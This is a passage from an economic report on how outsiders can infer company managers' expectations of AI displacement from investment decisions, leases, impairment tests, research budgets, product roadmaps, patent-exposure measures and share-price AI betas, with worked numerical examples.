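An outsider can learn little about the threat from a very profitable project. If the same building earned $40 million a year, the implied hazard would be about 31 percent and the median about 2.2 years, so even managers who expected to lose the business very soon would build it. If it earned only $15 million, the implied hazard would be 0.7 percent and the median more than 90 years. Approving such a marginal project would be strong evidence that managers see almost no threat. But mistakes about earnings also matter most for marginal projects. If the outsider estimates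 $15 million and the true figure is $18 million, the correct bound is 5.2 percent instead of 0.7 percent.

### The lowest probability that justifies protection

To see that managers are worried, an outsider needs to look at defensive spending, which is meant to protect existing profits from a threat by adopting the new technology or blocking rivals. Spending on the old business can't show that they are worried.

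Suppose the call-centre company would lose profits worth L = $2,000 million if AI displaced it. It can pay D = $200 million for an AI service of its own, which would save a share e = 0.5 of that loss. If the probability of displacement is p, the protection is worth p × 0.5 × 2,000, or $1,000 million times p. Paying $200 million makes sense only if p is at least 20 percent. In general,

p ≥ D / (eL)

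This probability covers however long the protection lasts. If that is five years, 20 percent means a hazard of about 4.5 percent a year. Managers who bought the protection and also approved the $25-million-a-year building would then believe the hazard is between 4.5 and 14 percent a year, which puts the median time to displacement between about 5 and 15 years. The comparison works only if both decisions concern the same product line and the AI service would not itself keep the building in use.

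The share e is the least reliable number here, because it depends on what managers think their protection will achieve. The minimum probability would be 12.5 percent if they expected to save 80 percent of the loss, and 40 percent if they expected to save 25 percent. The purchase may also have benefits besides protection. If the AI service would cut the wage bill by $120 million whether or not a rival appeared, only $80 million of its price is for protection, and the minimum probability drops to 8 percent.

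A huge potential loss can justify spending even when managers think displacement is unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that companies may be investing in AI because falling behind a successful competitor would be catastrophic, not because they have concluded that transformative AI is imminent. If L were $20 billion in the example, the same $200 million in spending would imply a probability of only 2 percent.

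Outsiders may also struggle to find D. Most large American companies seem to buy AI as a service, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, so much of their defensive spending is probably counted in operating costs. An outsider who finds only part of D gets a bound that is still true but weaker.

### What moves the bounds

The table shows how the upper bound for the $25-million-a-year building changes when one assumption changes at a time.

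| Assumption | Upper bound on the hazard | Median at that hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 14% a year | 4.8 years |
| Managers require a return of 13%, not 8% | 9% | 7.4 years |
| Waiting would have been worth $25 million | 8% | 8.7 years |
| The company can sell the building for $30 million when displacement comes | 22% | 3.1 years |
| A subsidy pays $20 million of the cost | 22% | 3.2 years |
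| Displacement destroys only half of the building's remaining value | 29% | 2.4 years |

The discount rate is the easiest of these to get wrong. The building breaks even at a fixed total of r + h, so every percentage point added to r takes one off h. The textbook choice is the firm's cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders require. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, collected the rates that about 3,000 firms mentioned in conference calls with analysts, and found that these rates averaged 3 points above the cost of capital. Among American firms, the gap had grown to 5 points by 2020. An outsider who used the cost of capital would therefore overestimate the danger managers were willing to accept.

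However, part of that gap may reflect the displacement risk that the outsider wants to measure. Gormsen and Huber found larger gaps at firms with more firm-specific risk, which includes the risk of displacement. If managers have raised their required return from 8 to 13 percent because they fear AI, the outsider should leave r at 8. The timing of the increase helps show whether AI was the reason. Most firms change their discount rates less than once in five years, so a rate last set in 2020 is unlikely to reflect much fear of generative AI.

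Resale value raises the upper bound because the company has less to lose. More generally, the outsider can't separate the chance of displacement from the share of value it would destroy. Duffie shows that a bond's price depends only on the product of the hazard and the loss, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the price unchanged. If a call centre could easily become an ordinary office, the outsider can learn little about AI from the calculation without knowing what the office would be worth.

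The option to abandon has a similar effect. A company that had to keep paying staff and rent after the calls had gone would accept less risk than the formula implies, but the right to close limits that loss. That right also makes it hard to draw conclusions from a business that stays open. *Invest or Exit?* (2019) models a firm with declining profits and finds that it can be right to invest more if the decline hasn't gone too far. It can also be right to stay open at a loss for a while, because the firm can still close later.

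Managers who could have waited but built anyway gave up the option value of waiting, so what they built must have been worth more to them than its cost. This lowers the upper bound, but by less if a rival might have taken the customers while they waited.

Managers who cancel a building may believe the hazard is well below 14 percent and only be waiting for news, so a cancellation doesn't give the opposite bound. *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs* (2021) describes a related pattern, in which a firm that expects a better technology delays buying the existing one, which it would otherwise buy at once. It may then buy when the market has worsened, because the breakthrough hasn't come and the firm is less hopeful of benefiting from it soon. Buying new equipment in a weakening market could therefore mean that managers no longer expect the new technology soon.

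Managers' own motives can work like a subsidy. An executive who enjoys running a larger company will approve buildings even when the displacement hazard is too high for shareholders. Other motives can also inflate defensive spending. If half of the $200 million AI programme is meant to impress investors, the minimum probability falls from 20 to 10 percent.

Risk aversion weakens the lower bound but not the upper one. People pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster, so prices imply higher probabilities than anyone believes. Hull, Predescu and White's *Bond prices, default probabilities and risk premiums* gives the example of a seven-year A-rated bond whose price implies a default probability almost ten times the historical one. Managers who buy protection for the same reason may believe that the probability is well below 20 percent. The upper bound from the call centre still holds,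 because managers who dislike the risk and build anyway must think the hazard is even lower than that bound.

A single spending decision can't show both what a firm's managers want and what they believe. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates this with a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Many people offer half. Some may be generous, while others may be selfish but expect a lower offer to be refused. Of six combinations of motive and belief that Manski works through, four lead to the same even split. Similarly, an outsider who attributes spending on a call centre entirely to the managers' beliefs about AI has assumed what they want. Manski recommends asking people for their probabilities as well as observing their choices.

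### What patent renewals add

An outsider who can observe many decisions made at different prices can sometimes produce an estimate rather than just a bound. In many countries, a patent's owner must pay a fee every year or lose the patent. *Patent Renewal Data* (Pakes and Simpson, 1989) assumes that owners renew only if another year of protection is worth more than the fee. One renewal therefore gives a bound on one patent's value, while the share of patents renewed at each age helps show how values are distributed and how they change.

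Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, used this to estimate how quickly inventions stop making money. They had 1930s renewal records from Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and left out Germany because its pattern didn't fit their model. Owners drop a patent sooner if its revenue falls quickly or its renewal fee rises quickly, so records from a single country can't separate the two effects. Fees rose by about 9 percent a year in France and the Netherlands, and by 13 or 14 percent in Britain and Switzerland. By comparing how fast owners dropped patents in each country, they could estimate how sensitive renewals were to fees, and then how fast revenue must have been falling.

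They estimated 25 percent a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 18 to 36 percent. Earlier researchers had usually assumed 4 to 7 percent, as if knowledge wore out like machinery. A survey of about 35 firms with long research experience supported the higher figure. The firms said the results of their research on new products took nine years on average to become "virtually obsolete". At 5 percent a year, those products would still have been earning 64 percent of their original revenue after nine years.

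Their 25 percent is a gradual decline, whereas h is the chance of a sudden loss. The call-centre formula gives the same answer for both, because e^(−ht) can be either the probability that all the earnings survive or the share that remains. A company that expects its earnings to shrink by 14 percent a year will therefore build the same call centres as one that expects a 14 percent chance each year of losing everything. In the first case, 4.8 years is the time the earnings take to halve.

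Patent owners also had an easier forecast to make, because they needed to look only one year ahead, while the call-centre managers have to look ten. And the patent data covered a whole population of similar decisions with published prices, which nobody has for AI. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) scores the hazard of failing to act on AI from public data and Barr's own ratings of companies, not from spending decisions. The score could be useful to an investor, but it measures Barr's opinion of the threat instead of the managers'.

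### Finding the numbers in company accounts

Companies seldom publish what one building cost and what they expect it to earn. They do publish other commitments with dates attached.

| Commitment | Where a listed company usually discloses it | Whose expectations it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Customer contracts | The revenue note, under "remaining performance obligations" | Customers and managers |
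| Leases | The lease note, which lists future payments by period | Managers, as tenants |
| Debt | The debt note, which lists repayments by date | Lenders and managers |
| Asset lives | The note on accounting policies or on property and equipment | Managers and auditors |
| Impairment tests | The goodwill note, or the note on critical estimates | Managers and auditors |

Contracts can set the earliest possible displacement date, whatever anyone believes. If contracts worth 30 percent of the call-centre company's revenue end in December 2027, another 30 percent in December 2028 and the rest a year later, the company can't lose half its revenue before 2029 unless customers can cancel. Published figures for contracted revenue may be incomplete. Accounting rules let companies leave out contracts of a year or less and some that they bill by usage, so a firm that charges banks per minute may disclose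 very little.

Leases may be the best evidence of the five, because the calculation doesn't depend on the building's earnings. Suppose the company can rent an office for $10 million a year and leave whenever it likes, or for $9 million a year if it commits to ten years. It expects to earn the same from the calls either way. At a discount rate of 8 percent, the ten-year lease is the better deal only if the hazard is below about 2.5 percent a year, which corresponds to a median of 28 years. Choosing the flexible lease implies a hazard above 2.5 percent. Either choice therefore gives a bound on the hazard, and the upper bound is much tighter than the one from the $100 million building. The calculation assumes that the company can't sublet the office and has no other reason to move. A company's accounts show which lease it signed, but not the alternatives it turned down.

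The lease note also contains a forecast of whether the company will stay. When a lease can be renewed, accountants count the extra years only if the tenant is "reasonably certain" to stay. A company that stops counting them has become less sure it will need the space.

Debt is harder to interpret. A company that borrows for ten years may expect to be in business that long, but managers who fear displacement also have a reason to borrow for as long as possible, because lenders then carry part of the risk. Lenders' willingness to make a ten-year loan is better evidence, although they care about whether the company can repay, and a displaced company may still be able to do so from other income.

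An asset's accounting life is the period over which a company spreads the asset's cost in its accounts. If the call centre would physically last ten years but managers think the hazard is 14 percent, they should expect to use it for 5.3 years on average. Cutting its accounting life from ten years to seven would imply a hazard of about 7.6 percent, if AI were the only reason for the cut. Companies must disclose the effect of such a change when it is large enough to matter to investors. But managers have some freedom in choosing accounting lives, and a shorter one immediately lowers reported profit, which is a particular issue for data centres.

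### What an impairment test can show

An impairment test checks whether a business is still worth at least the value recorded in its owner's accounts. The company in the earlier example earns $10 million a year and would be worth $143 million at a 7 percent discount rate with no risk of displacement. If the accounts value it at $120 million, it passes only if the hazard is below 1.3 percent, but if they value it at $80 million, it passes at any hazard up to 5.5 percent. A pass is therefore informative only when the recorded value is close to what the business would be worth with no risk of displacement.

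Paragraphs 126 to 134 of IAS 36 require companies that follow international standards to publish some of the assumptions behind these tests. PKF's *Why the FRC is focussing on the reporting of impairments* warns that the average cost of capital is only a starting point for the discount rate, which managers should adjust for the risks of the particular business. If a reasonably possible change in a key assumption would wipe out the margin for a business with a lot of goodwill, the company must also say how far that assumption would have to change to do so, which is close to publishing an implied hazard. The details may change, because the IFRS Foundation (2026), which oversees the standards, expected the next step in its project on goodwill and impairment disclosures in the second half of 2026.

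Actual write-downs are often late. Tripadvisor, a travel-review site that depends on search engines for visitors, recorded no goodwill impairment in 2023, 2024 or 2025, according to Note 6 of its annual report. In November 2026 it wrote off $369.5 million on its hotels business, which management blamed on sustained deterioration and changes in search. By then the company's quarterly revenue was already 21 percent lower than a year earlier. The write-down shows only that the business had become worth less than the figure in the accounts, which the fall in revenue had already given reason to suspect. It does not confirm that the loss of search traffic was permanent, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *TripAdvisor Q3 2026* (2026) claimed.

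A write-down can also happen without any new forecast from managers. Griffin (2026) reported for Ticker Report that the payments company Fiserv wrote off $6.45 billion in the third quarter of 2026 because of a sustained fall in its share price, while leaving its outlook for the year unchanged. Counting both the fall in the shares and the write-down as evidence would count the same thing twice. IAS 36 also treats a rise in market interest rates as a sign of possible impairment, according to Deloitte's *Closing Out*. In the example above, raising the discount rate from 7 to 8 percent cuts the company's value from $143 million to $125 million, exactly as a new displacement hazard of 1 percent would.

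### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake to make is treating a bound as a best estimate. Suppose an outsider thinks the managers' hazard could be anything from 0 to 30 percent, with every value equally likely. Learning that they approved the $25-million-a-year building rules out everything above 14 percent. The average of what remains is about 7 percent, which corresponds to a median of nearly ten years. Reporting the bound itself would give a median of 4.8 years and make the managers look twice as worried as they probably are. Defensive spending gives a minimum probability instead, so reporting that bound as an estimate makes managers look too calm.

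An outsider who doesn't know how the risk is spread over time should report the median time to displacement rather than the annual hazard, because the median depends less on that spread. Suppose contracts protect all the call centre's earnings for three years, and the hazard is constant after that. The building breaks even at a hazard of about 50 percent a year once the contracts end, instead of 14 percent a year from the start, but the median time to displacement falls only from 4.8 years to 4.4.

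Outsiders also tend to date a belief by when the money appears in the accounts, which can be years too late. A company might approve a building in 2024, spend most of the money in 2025 and open it in 2026. The spending in its 2026 accounts would reflect what its managers believed in 2024, unless they could have stopped the project cheaply after approving it. Once they have spent $80 million of a $100 million budget, they need only compare the last $20 million with everything the building will earn. Finishing it would make sense even if they had come to expect displacement within a year or two.

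## What can be read from research budgets and product roadmaps?

A company that has paid for most of a call centre will usually finish it, even if its managers' beliefs have since changed. Research spending ought to follow their current beliefs more closely, because they can move engineers between projects within weeks. But many companies publish only their total R&D spending, which can stay the same while the projects it funds change completely.

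### Why total research spending is a weak signal

Most corporate research goes into businesses companies are already in. Companies in the United States paid for $832 billion of R&D worldwide in 2023, and only about 16 percent of it went to business areas or product lines that were new to them. These figures come from *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*, published by NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency. Development made up 79 percent of the R&D that businesses carried out in the United States, and NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* defines development to include improving existing products. So a software company that raises its research budget may be replacing its main product or just adding features to it.

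Total R&D spending also moves slowly. About half of what companies spent on their own R&D in the United States went on salaries and benefits, and another 12 percent on stock-based pay. *Research and Development as Investment* explains that firms tend to smooth their spending to avoid laying off engineers, because much of what a company learns from research stays in their heads. Yan Chen, a business professor, told R&D Today that firms typically close half the gap between their past and target research intensity (research spending as a share of sales) in a year.

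Suppose managers have given up on a product and want to cut research from 12 percent of sales to 4 percent. At the typical speed Chen found, research would still be 8 percent of sales after one year and 6 percent after two. An outsider who mistook the 8 percent for the managers' goal would think they wanted to cut research by a third instead of two-thirds. Chen found that firms with more cash and less debt adjust faster, so this mistake should be smaller for these firms.

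Stock-based pay can also mislead outsiders. If a company's share price halves and it grants its engineers the same number of shares, the new awards cost half as much in the accounts. Reported research spending would fall, and managers would seem to have cut research because they feared AI, even though only investors had changed their view of the company.

### Accounting and tax rules

A company that builds software can sometimes capitalise the cost, which means recording it as an asset and spreading the expense over several years. American rules on internal-use software generally cover programs that customers use over the internet. Under the version of these rules issued in September 2025, a company starts capitalising once managers have committed the money and will probably finish the project, according to Mondaq.

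These rules can make reported research spending rise when actual spending hasn't. Ben Wempe, an accountant, told Thomson Reuters that companies can't currently record much of their AI development as an asset, because refining a model is often like fixing bugs. If a company moves engineers who cost $20 million a year from a capitalised software project to refining an AI model, its research expense rises by $20 million, even though its payroll hasn't changed. New rules take effect for fiscal years beginning after 15 December 2027, but companies may adopt them early (EY, 2025), so two similar companies could use different rules in the same year.

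Tax rules affect how much cash a company has for research and where research is cheapest, though they don't change the R&D figure in its accounts. According to the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-28* (2025), from 2022 companies had to spread their tax deductions for domestic research over five years, and for foreign research over fifteen. Because the five years began halfway through the first year, a company that spent $100 million on domestic research in 2022 could deduct only $10 million that year. At a tax rate of 21 percent, it paid $18.9 million more tax that year than if it had deducted the full amount.

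Since 2025 companies have again been able to deduct the cost of domestic research, including software development, immediately, while the cost of foreign research must still be deducted over fifteen years. They can also deduct any domestic research costs from 2022 to 2024 that they haven't yet deducted. A profitable company that spent $100 million on domestic research in each of those years would have $210 million left to deduct, which could cut its tax bill by $44 million. If it then hired more engineers in Texas and fewer in India, an outsider could easily mistake a response to the tax rules for a response to AI.

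A new rule will require American public companies to show how much of each main expense, including R&D, is employee pay (Deloitte, *FASB Issues Final Standard on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses (DISE)*). It applies to annual periods beginning after 15 December 2026 (Deloitte, *FASB Proposes Clarification to Effective Date of ASU*, 2024). The disclosures will help with the accounting problems, but they won't show whether the employees are working on the old product or the new one.

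### Splitting up a flat budget

An outsider can often work out the split from other evidence. For example, an imaginary company whose software directs a bank's phone calls to the right employee might spend $200 million on research in 2023 and the same amount in 2026.

In 2024 the company bought an AI start-up that was spending $30 million a year on research. The purchase price doesn't normally count as R&D, but the engineers' salaries do from then on. If the company kept those engineers and its total R&D spending is still $200 million, it must have cut $30 million elsewhere. Its segment report, which breaks down results by division, shows that the cut was in the division that sells the old software, where research spending has dropped from $170 million to $90 million.

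Patents and hiring help to divide up that $90 million. Patent offices sort applications into classes by technology, and the company's applications in the class that covers call routing have fallen from 40 a year to 8. Most of the division's job adverts now ask for people to fix faults and security holes. The outsider might arrive at these estimates:

| Research on | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New features for the old software | $130 million | $30 million |
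| Keeping the old software working | $40 million | $60 million |
| An AI service that answers calls | $30 million | $110 million |
| Total | $200 million | $200 million |

The managers have evidently decided that the old software is no longer worth improving much, and have put most of the savings into its possible replacement.

Real evidence is rarely this clear. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after a company files them, so the drop in patents reflects decisions that managers made well before 2026. A patent on speech recognition might protect either the new service or a feature of the old software. Segment figures can also obscure how a business is performing, as Kodak's obscured its digital losses.

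### What a roadmap discloses

Besides launch dates, a roadmap often says when the company will retire old products and how long it will support each version. Long support periods look like confidence that a product will last, but they are weak evidence. In 2020 the German company SAP promised to maintain its main business software, S/4HANA, until at least the end of 2040. If AI products took all its customers by 2032, SAP would have nobody left to support, so the promise would cost it very little. (It would cost much more if a few large customers stayed.)

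Retiring a product early is far more revealing. Customers forced to switch will compare the replacement with rivals' products, and some will leave. Managers would seldom take that risk with a profitable product unless they thought its customers were likely to leave anyway, or that supporting it was holding back a better one.

Pricing can show which threat managers have in mind. Suppose a bank has 1,000 employees answering calls and pays the software company $100 a month for each of them, or $1.2 million a year. If AI takes over 60 percent of the work and the bank keeps 400 employees, the company's revenue falls to $480,000. The company could instead charge for each call, whether a person or an AI system answers it. Suppose this would bring in $1.08 million a year, regardless of how many people the bank employs. By the reasoning used earlier for defensive spending, charging per call is worthwhile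 if the managers see at least a 17 percent chance that the bank will cut those jobs.

That 17 percent is the chance that customers will need fewer users, not the chance that they will leave. If the bank switched to a rival's AI system and its calls no longer passed through the company's software, charging per call wouldn't help. Managers who mainly feared losing customers this way would have more reason to offer long contracts or build a competing service.

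Who can buy the AI product also matters. A company that sells it only as an add-on for customers of its main software is still protecting that software. If the company sells the AI product separately, and pays salespeople commission when a customer drops the old software for it, its managers have accepted that the two will compete. They are either less worried about losing the old profits or more convinced that they will lose them anyway.

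### Why announcements are cheap

A company can put an AI service on its roadmap without employing anyone to build it. If ten banks that each pay the company $1.2 million a year wait a year for the service instead of switching to a rival, the announcement has kept $12 million in revenue for the company.

In the software industry, "vaporware" is a product announced long before it exists. In 2001, Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao concluded from a game-theoretic model and data on software announcements that some firms announce early to discourage rivals from developing competing products. An announcement costs these firms little. Many products are late for innocent reasons, since engineers often underestimate how long software takes, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is bluffing or just optimistic before the launch date passes.

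The only serious risk of announcing a new product early is that customers may stop buying the old one while they wait. A company with large sales to lose therefore risks more than a start-up does by making the same announcement.

Regulators have punished some companies for exaggerating their use of AI, a practice called AI washing. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions (Fortune, 2024). Delphia had said that its AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The two firms paid a total of $400,000 to settle.

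In January 2025 the SEC took action against Presto Automation, a formerly listed company, according to the consultancy StoneTurn. Presto sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants and claimed that it removed the need for employees to take orders. The SEC found that most orders still needed human help. Anyone who had used Presto's claims to judge how soon AI would replace people on the telephone would have been badly misled.

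Claims about demand can be just as unreliable. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) describes settled charges alleging that an AI start-up and its founder misrepresented, among other things, the company's existing customer demand. If incumbents and analysts believe start-ups that exaggerate demand, they will expect displacement too soon.

Investors are also suing more often. They filed 15 AI-related class actions in the United States in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (2026). Those 15 accounted for nearly three-quarters of the losses investors alleged in securities class actions, so exaggeration may be getting more expensive. But American law generally protects companies from investor lawsuits over forecasts that come with proper warnings. Falsely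 claiming to use AI to answer calls already is therefore much riskier for a company than announcing a plan to do so by 2028.

### Ranking signals by the cost of reversing them

If changing course costs nothing, managers can make an announcement whatever they believe, and its likelihood ratio is close to 1. This is a rough ranking from weakest to strongest:

| Signal | Cost of reversing it |
|---|---|
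| Saying that the company is investing in AI | Almost nothing |
| Putting a launch date on a roadmap | Some annoyed customers |
| Advertising jobs for AI engineers | Little until somebody accepts |
| Moving engineers from the old product to an AI product | Months of lost work on both |
| Charging per task instead of per user | Renegotiated contracts and perhaps lost customers |
| Buying an AI company | Often most of the price |
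| Retiring the main product | Usually prohibitive, because the customers have moved |

The strength of a signal depends on the company's size, since a $5 million acquisition means little to a company worth $50 billion. The strongest signals also tend to come last. Most companies retire a main product only when its customers are already leaving, and by then outsiders can see the problem in the revenue. Reassigned engineers and new pricing are probably the most useful early warnings, because they cost the company enough to be meaningful and can come years before a product's retirement date.

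### What investors want to see

Investors can push managers to spend in ways that don't match the managers' own beliefs. INFORMS's *Securities Analysts’ Reports Slow Adoption of New Technology* (2010) describes a study by Mary Benner of the Wharton School of 814 reports on Kodak and Polaroid by securities analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy. Between 1990 and 1996, the analysts mentioned Kodak's film-based Advanced Photo System 144 times and its Photo CD 38 times. They never mentioned Kodak's new digital camera, the DCS 100, and they cited film as a reason when they upgraded the company's shares.

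Benner found the same thing when internet calling began to threaten landlines. In 420 reports on four American telephone companies from 2002 to 2005, analysts ignored the companies' own internet-calling products. They mentioned the companies' applications to sell long-distance service nearly 800 times.

The analysts had some excuse, since the DCS 100 was too expensive for most photographers and could hardly have affected Kodak's profits, and demand for film was still growing. But the film-based products they liked generally didn't succeed either. An outsider who relied on their reports would have known little about Kodak's work in digital photography.

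This pressure seems to affect budgets as well as publicity. Benner and Ranganathan (2011), in *Offsetting Illegitimacy*, studied companies in photography, telephones and newspapers between 2000 and 2007, with food companies as a comparison. When analysts' recommendations got worse, companies' capital expenditure tended to fall the following year, and this pattern was stronger in the threatened industries. The study compared each company with itself over time and allowed for its revenue, earnings and debt. Still, analysts may have downgraded companies whose prospects were worsening, where managers would have cut spending anyway. The data also don't separate spending on the new technology from spending on the old.

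Companies that kept investing despite poor recommendations were more likely to announce plans to buy back their own shares. A buyback normally looks like harvesting, since a company with good uses for its cash should keep it. In these industries, managers may instead have announced buybacks to placate shareholders while spending heavily on the new technology. A company can also announce a buyback and never carry it out.

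Analysts' preferences change, however. In *Measuring Up* (2017), Benner and Ranganathan found that analysts first pressed telephone companies to reverse their changes of strategy, then came to favour them as they paid more attention to growth. *Divergent Reactions to Convergent Strategies* found that analysts were more favourable to cable companies than to telephone companies as the two moved into the same markets, because their investors wanted different things. Two incumbents with the same forecast could therefore face opposite pressure. The AI-washing cases suggest that many investors now want to hear about AI, so companies today may be more tempted to exaggerate their AI work than to neglect it.

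An increase in spending is stronger evidence that a company fears displacement when investors dislike the spending. Verizon was increasing its capital spending in October 2004 when its chief executive, Ivan Seidenberg, told analysts that the company "cannot be afraid of you". Suppose analysts oppose spending on AI, and 30 percent of companies that fear displacement increase it anyway, compared with 5 percent of companies that don't. An increase then has a likelihood ratio of 6, meaning it is six times as likely at a company that fears displacement as at one that doesn't. If analysts applaud AI spending and the figures are 90 and 60 percent, the ratio is only 1.5.

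## What do filings, job adverts and market prices add?

Telephone companies' managers and the analysts who followed them disagreed about what was coming, so an outsider needs separate evidence about each group. Managers decide how many people to hire, while investors price shares and bonds, usually without knowing which customers have renewed their contracts. Researchers can also measure the threat without relying on what managers say, by comparing a company's technology with other firms' inventions.

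### Matching annual reports to patents

Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Creative Destruction*, made this comparison for American listed companies from 1997 to 2019. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model summarises the patents each company received over five years.
2. Language models also summarise the technology described in each company's annual reports for the same years. One summary covers what the company sells and another covers what it uses internally.
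3. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts about similar subjects get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar they are, and is 1 if they point in the same direction.
4. For each company, the researchers multiply its similarity to every other company's patents by the value of those patents relative to their owner's assets, then add up the results.

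Suppose a speech-software maker's patents have a similarity of 0.6 to the call-centre company's technology and are worth 10 percent of the software maker's assets. Those patents add 0.06 (0.6 × 0.10) to the call-centre company's exposure. If a steelmaker's patents have a similarity of 0.1 and are worth 20 percent of its assets, they add 0.02.

Companies with one standard deviation more exposure had profit growth 10.6 percent lower over the next year and 29.0 percent lower over five years. Average profit growth over five years was 15.3 percent, so a company this much more exposed than average would typically have shrunk. (These are logarithmic changes, and a gap of 29 leaves profits about 25 percent lower than they would otherwise have been.)

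Physical capital fell further behind than profits, by 14.6 percent after one year and 44.1 percent after five. So companies whose technology was close to other firms' valuable inventions usually ended up with less equipment and fewer buildings, as they would if their managers were harvesting. But the capital figures don't separate the old business from the new one, and managers may have cut investment only because profits were already falling.

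The exposure measure would have flagged Kodak in time, but would not have singled it out. From 1997 to 2000, just before demand for film started to fall, Kodak was more exposed than about 81 percent of consumer-goods companies. The measure would have been little use as a warning about Cisco, which makes networking equipment. Cisco's share of the market for Ethernet switches fell from about 62 percent in 2013 to 55 percent in 2017, yet by 2017 to 2019 its exposure ranked near the bottom fifth of its sector, which Kakhbod and colleagues see as a sign that it adapted.

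The language models may have been trained on text about what happened to companies like Kodak, which could have influenced their summaries. To check, the researchers replaced each company's exposure with its value from one, three or five years earlier. The three- and five-year-old values predicted profits much less well, which suggests that the match between current inventions and current technology matters. This makes hindsight a less likely explanation but doesn't completely rule it out.

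The method also misses trade secrets, unpatented business models and inventions by unlisted companies. A privately owned start-up that answers banks' calls using somebody else's AI model would not raise the call-centre company's measured exposure, yet such start-ups may be the most important kind of rival for generative AI. The data also end in 2019, so the results show how companies fared against earlier technologies.

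### Measuring exposure from share prices

Share prices can reflect threats from unlisted companies, as long as investors know about those threats. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* uses share prices to estimate an exposure beta, which is how strongly a company's share price moves with AI use after allowing for movements in the whole market. The data on AI use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2 percent of the world's AI use. The data measure use in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

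An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using other software as it goes. The study counts the tokens in responses that end with the model calling on an outside tool, and calculates how fast that count grows each week. It then fits this equation to 26 weeks of each company's share returns:

company's return = a + β × growth in agent use + b × market return + error

The call-centre company's β is negative if its shares tend to do worse than overall market returns would predict in weeks when agent use grows unusually fast. A company that investors expect to profit from agents should have a positive β.

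The study also estimates a broad AI beta, using a measure that combines growth in total tokens, spending and active users. Agents and AI in general can affect a company quite differently, although the two betas have a correlation of about 0.6.

A beta estimated from 26 weeks of data is too noisy to be much use for judging one company. Suppose its shares typically move by 5 percent a week for reasons unrelated to AI or the market. The estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in agent use then has a standard error of about 5/√26, or 1 percentage point. Even in health care, the industry with the most negative agent beta, the average effect was only about half a percentage point. The method compares more than a thousand companies, so most of the noise averages out.

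A beta also measures the effect of news, so it can miss a threat that investors already expect. If everyone agrees that AI will take half the call-centre company's revenue in 2028, another week of rapid growth in agent use may not move its shares, and its beta would then be zero, like that of a company AI will never affect.

An earlier paper by three of the same economists, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), suggests that investors were repeatedly surprised. Between January 2024 and April 2026, shares with high broad AI betas earned 0.604 percentage points a week more than shares with low ones, or about 37 percent compounded over a year. Investors may have demanded extra returns for holding risky shares, or they may have repeatedly raised their expectations of what AI would do for these companies. In the second case, a forecast based on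 share prices in early 2024 would have underestimated AI's effects. Borri and colleagues caution that the period was short and that OpenRouter's users probably include an unusually large share of developers.

### Companies that gain from agents advertise fewer jobs

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* matched 34.8 million American job adverts to 1,784 listed companies. When a company's agent beta was one standard deviation higher, the number of jobs it advertised grew 2.11 percent less over the next six months and 3.20 percent less over nine.

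A company might have a high beta and advertise fewer jobs for some unrelated reason, such as a planned reorganisation. To address this, the study used betas from just before Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable programming agent, in September 2025, and compared job adverts before and after the release. Before it, companies with higher betas showed no significant difference in adverts. Over the following six months, their adverts grew 4.73 percent less for each standard deviation of beta, with the gap concentrated in less senior jobs. This is fairly good evidence that agents reduced hiring, though it still assumes that nothing else affected high-beta companies differently that autumn.

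A high beta means that a company's shares tend to rise when people use agents more. In the six months after the release, job adverts fell by about 6 percent at the quarter of companies with the highest betas and rose by about 1 percent at the quarter with the lowest. An outsider who took a hiring freeze as a sign of coming displacement would therefore often have picked out companies that investors expected to benefit.

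After the study controlled for industry and company characteristics, three established measures of how much of an occupation's work AI could do didn't reliably predict which companies would advertise fewer jobs.

### What the contrast means for capital spending

The study ran the same test on capital expenditure, comparing the three quarters after the release with a year earlier. On its own, a one-standard-deviation higher agent beta was associated with 5.9 percent faster growth. Controlling for broad AI exposure reduced that to 0.8 percent, which was no longer statistically significant. Broad exposure itself was associated with about 9 percent faster growth.

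The agent beta had seemed to predict capital spending only because companies that gain from agents tend to gain from AI in general. For example, a manufacturer of cooling equipment for data centres gains from any growth in AI use and could respond by building a new factory. An insurer that uses agents to process claims could rent them over the internet and hire fewer trainees. Someone who looked only at capital spending might conclude that the insurer was ignoring AI.

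A rise in capital spending among companies exposed to AI often means they expect AI to increase their sales, and doesn't show that they fear displacement. Flat capital spending is similarly weak evidence that managers see no threat. Research budgets don't help either, because neither beta significantly predicted research spending once the study controlled for industry and company characteristics.

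The 95 percent confidence interval for the agent effect on capital spending is wide, running from roughly −4 to +6 percent, so agents may well have some influence that the study couldn't detect. Broad exposure alone explained only about 3 percent of the differences in capital spending growth between companies, so knowing one company's beta helps very little in interpreting its new building.

### AI can replace a company's workers or its product

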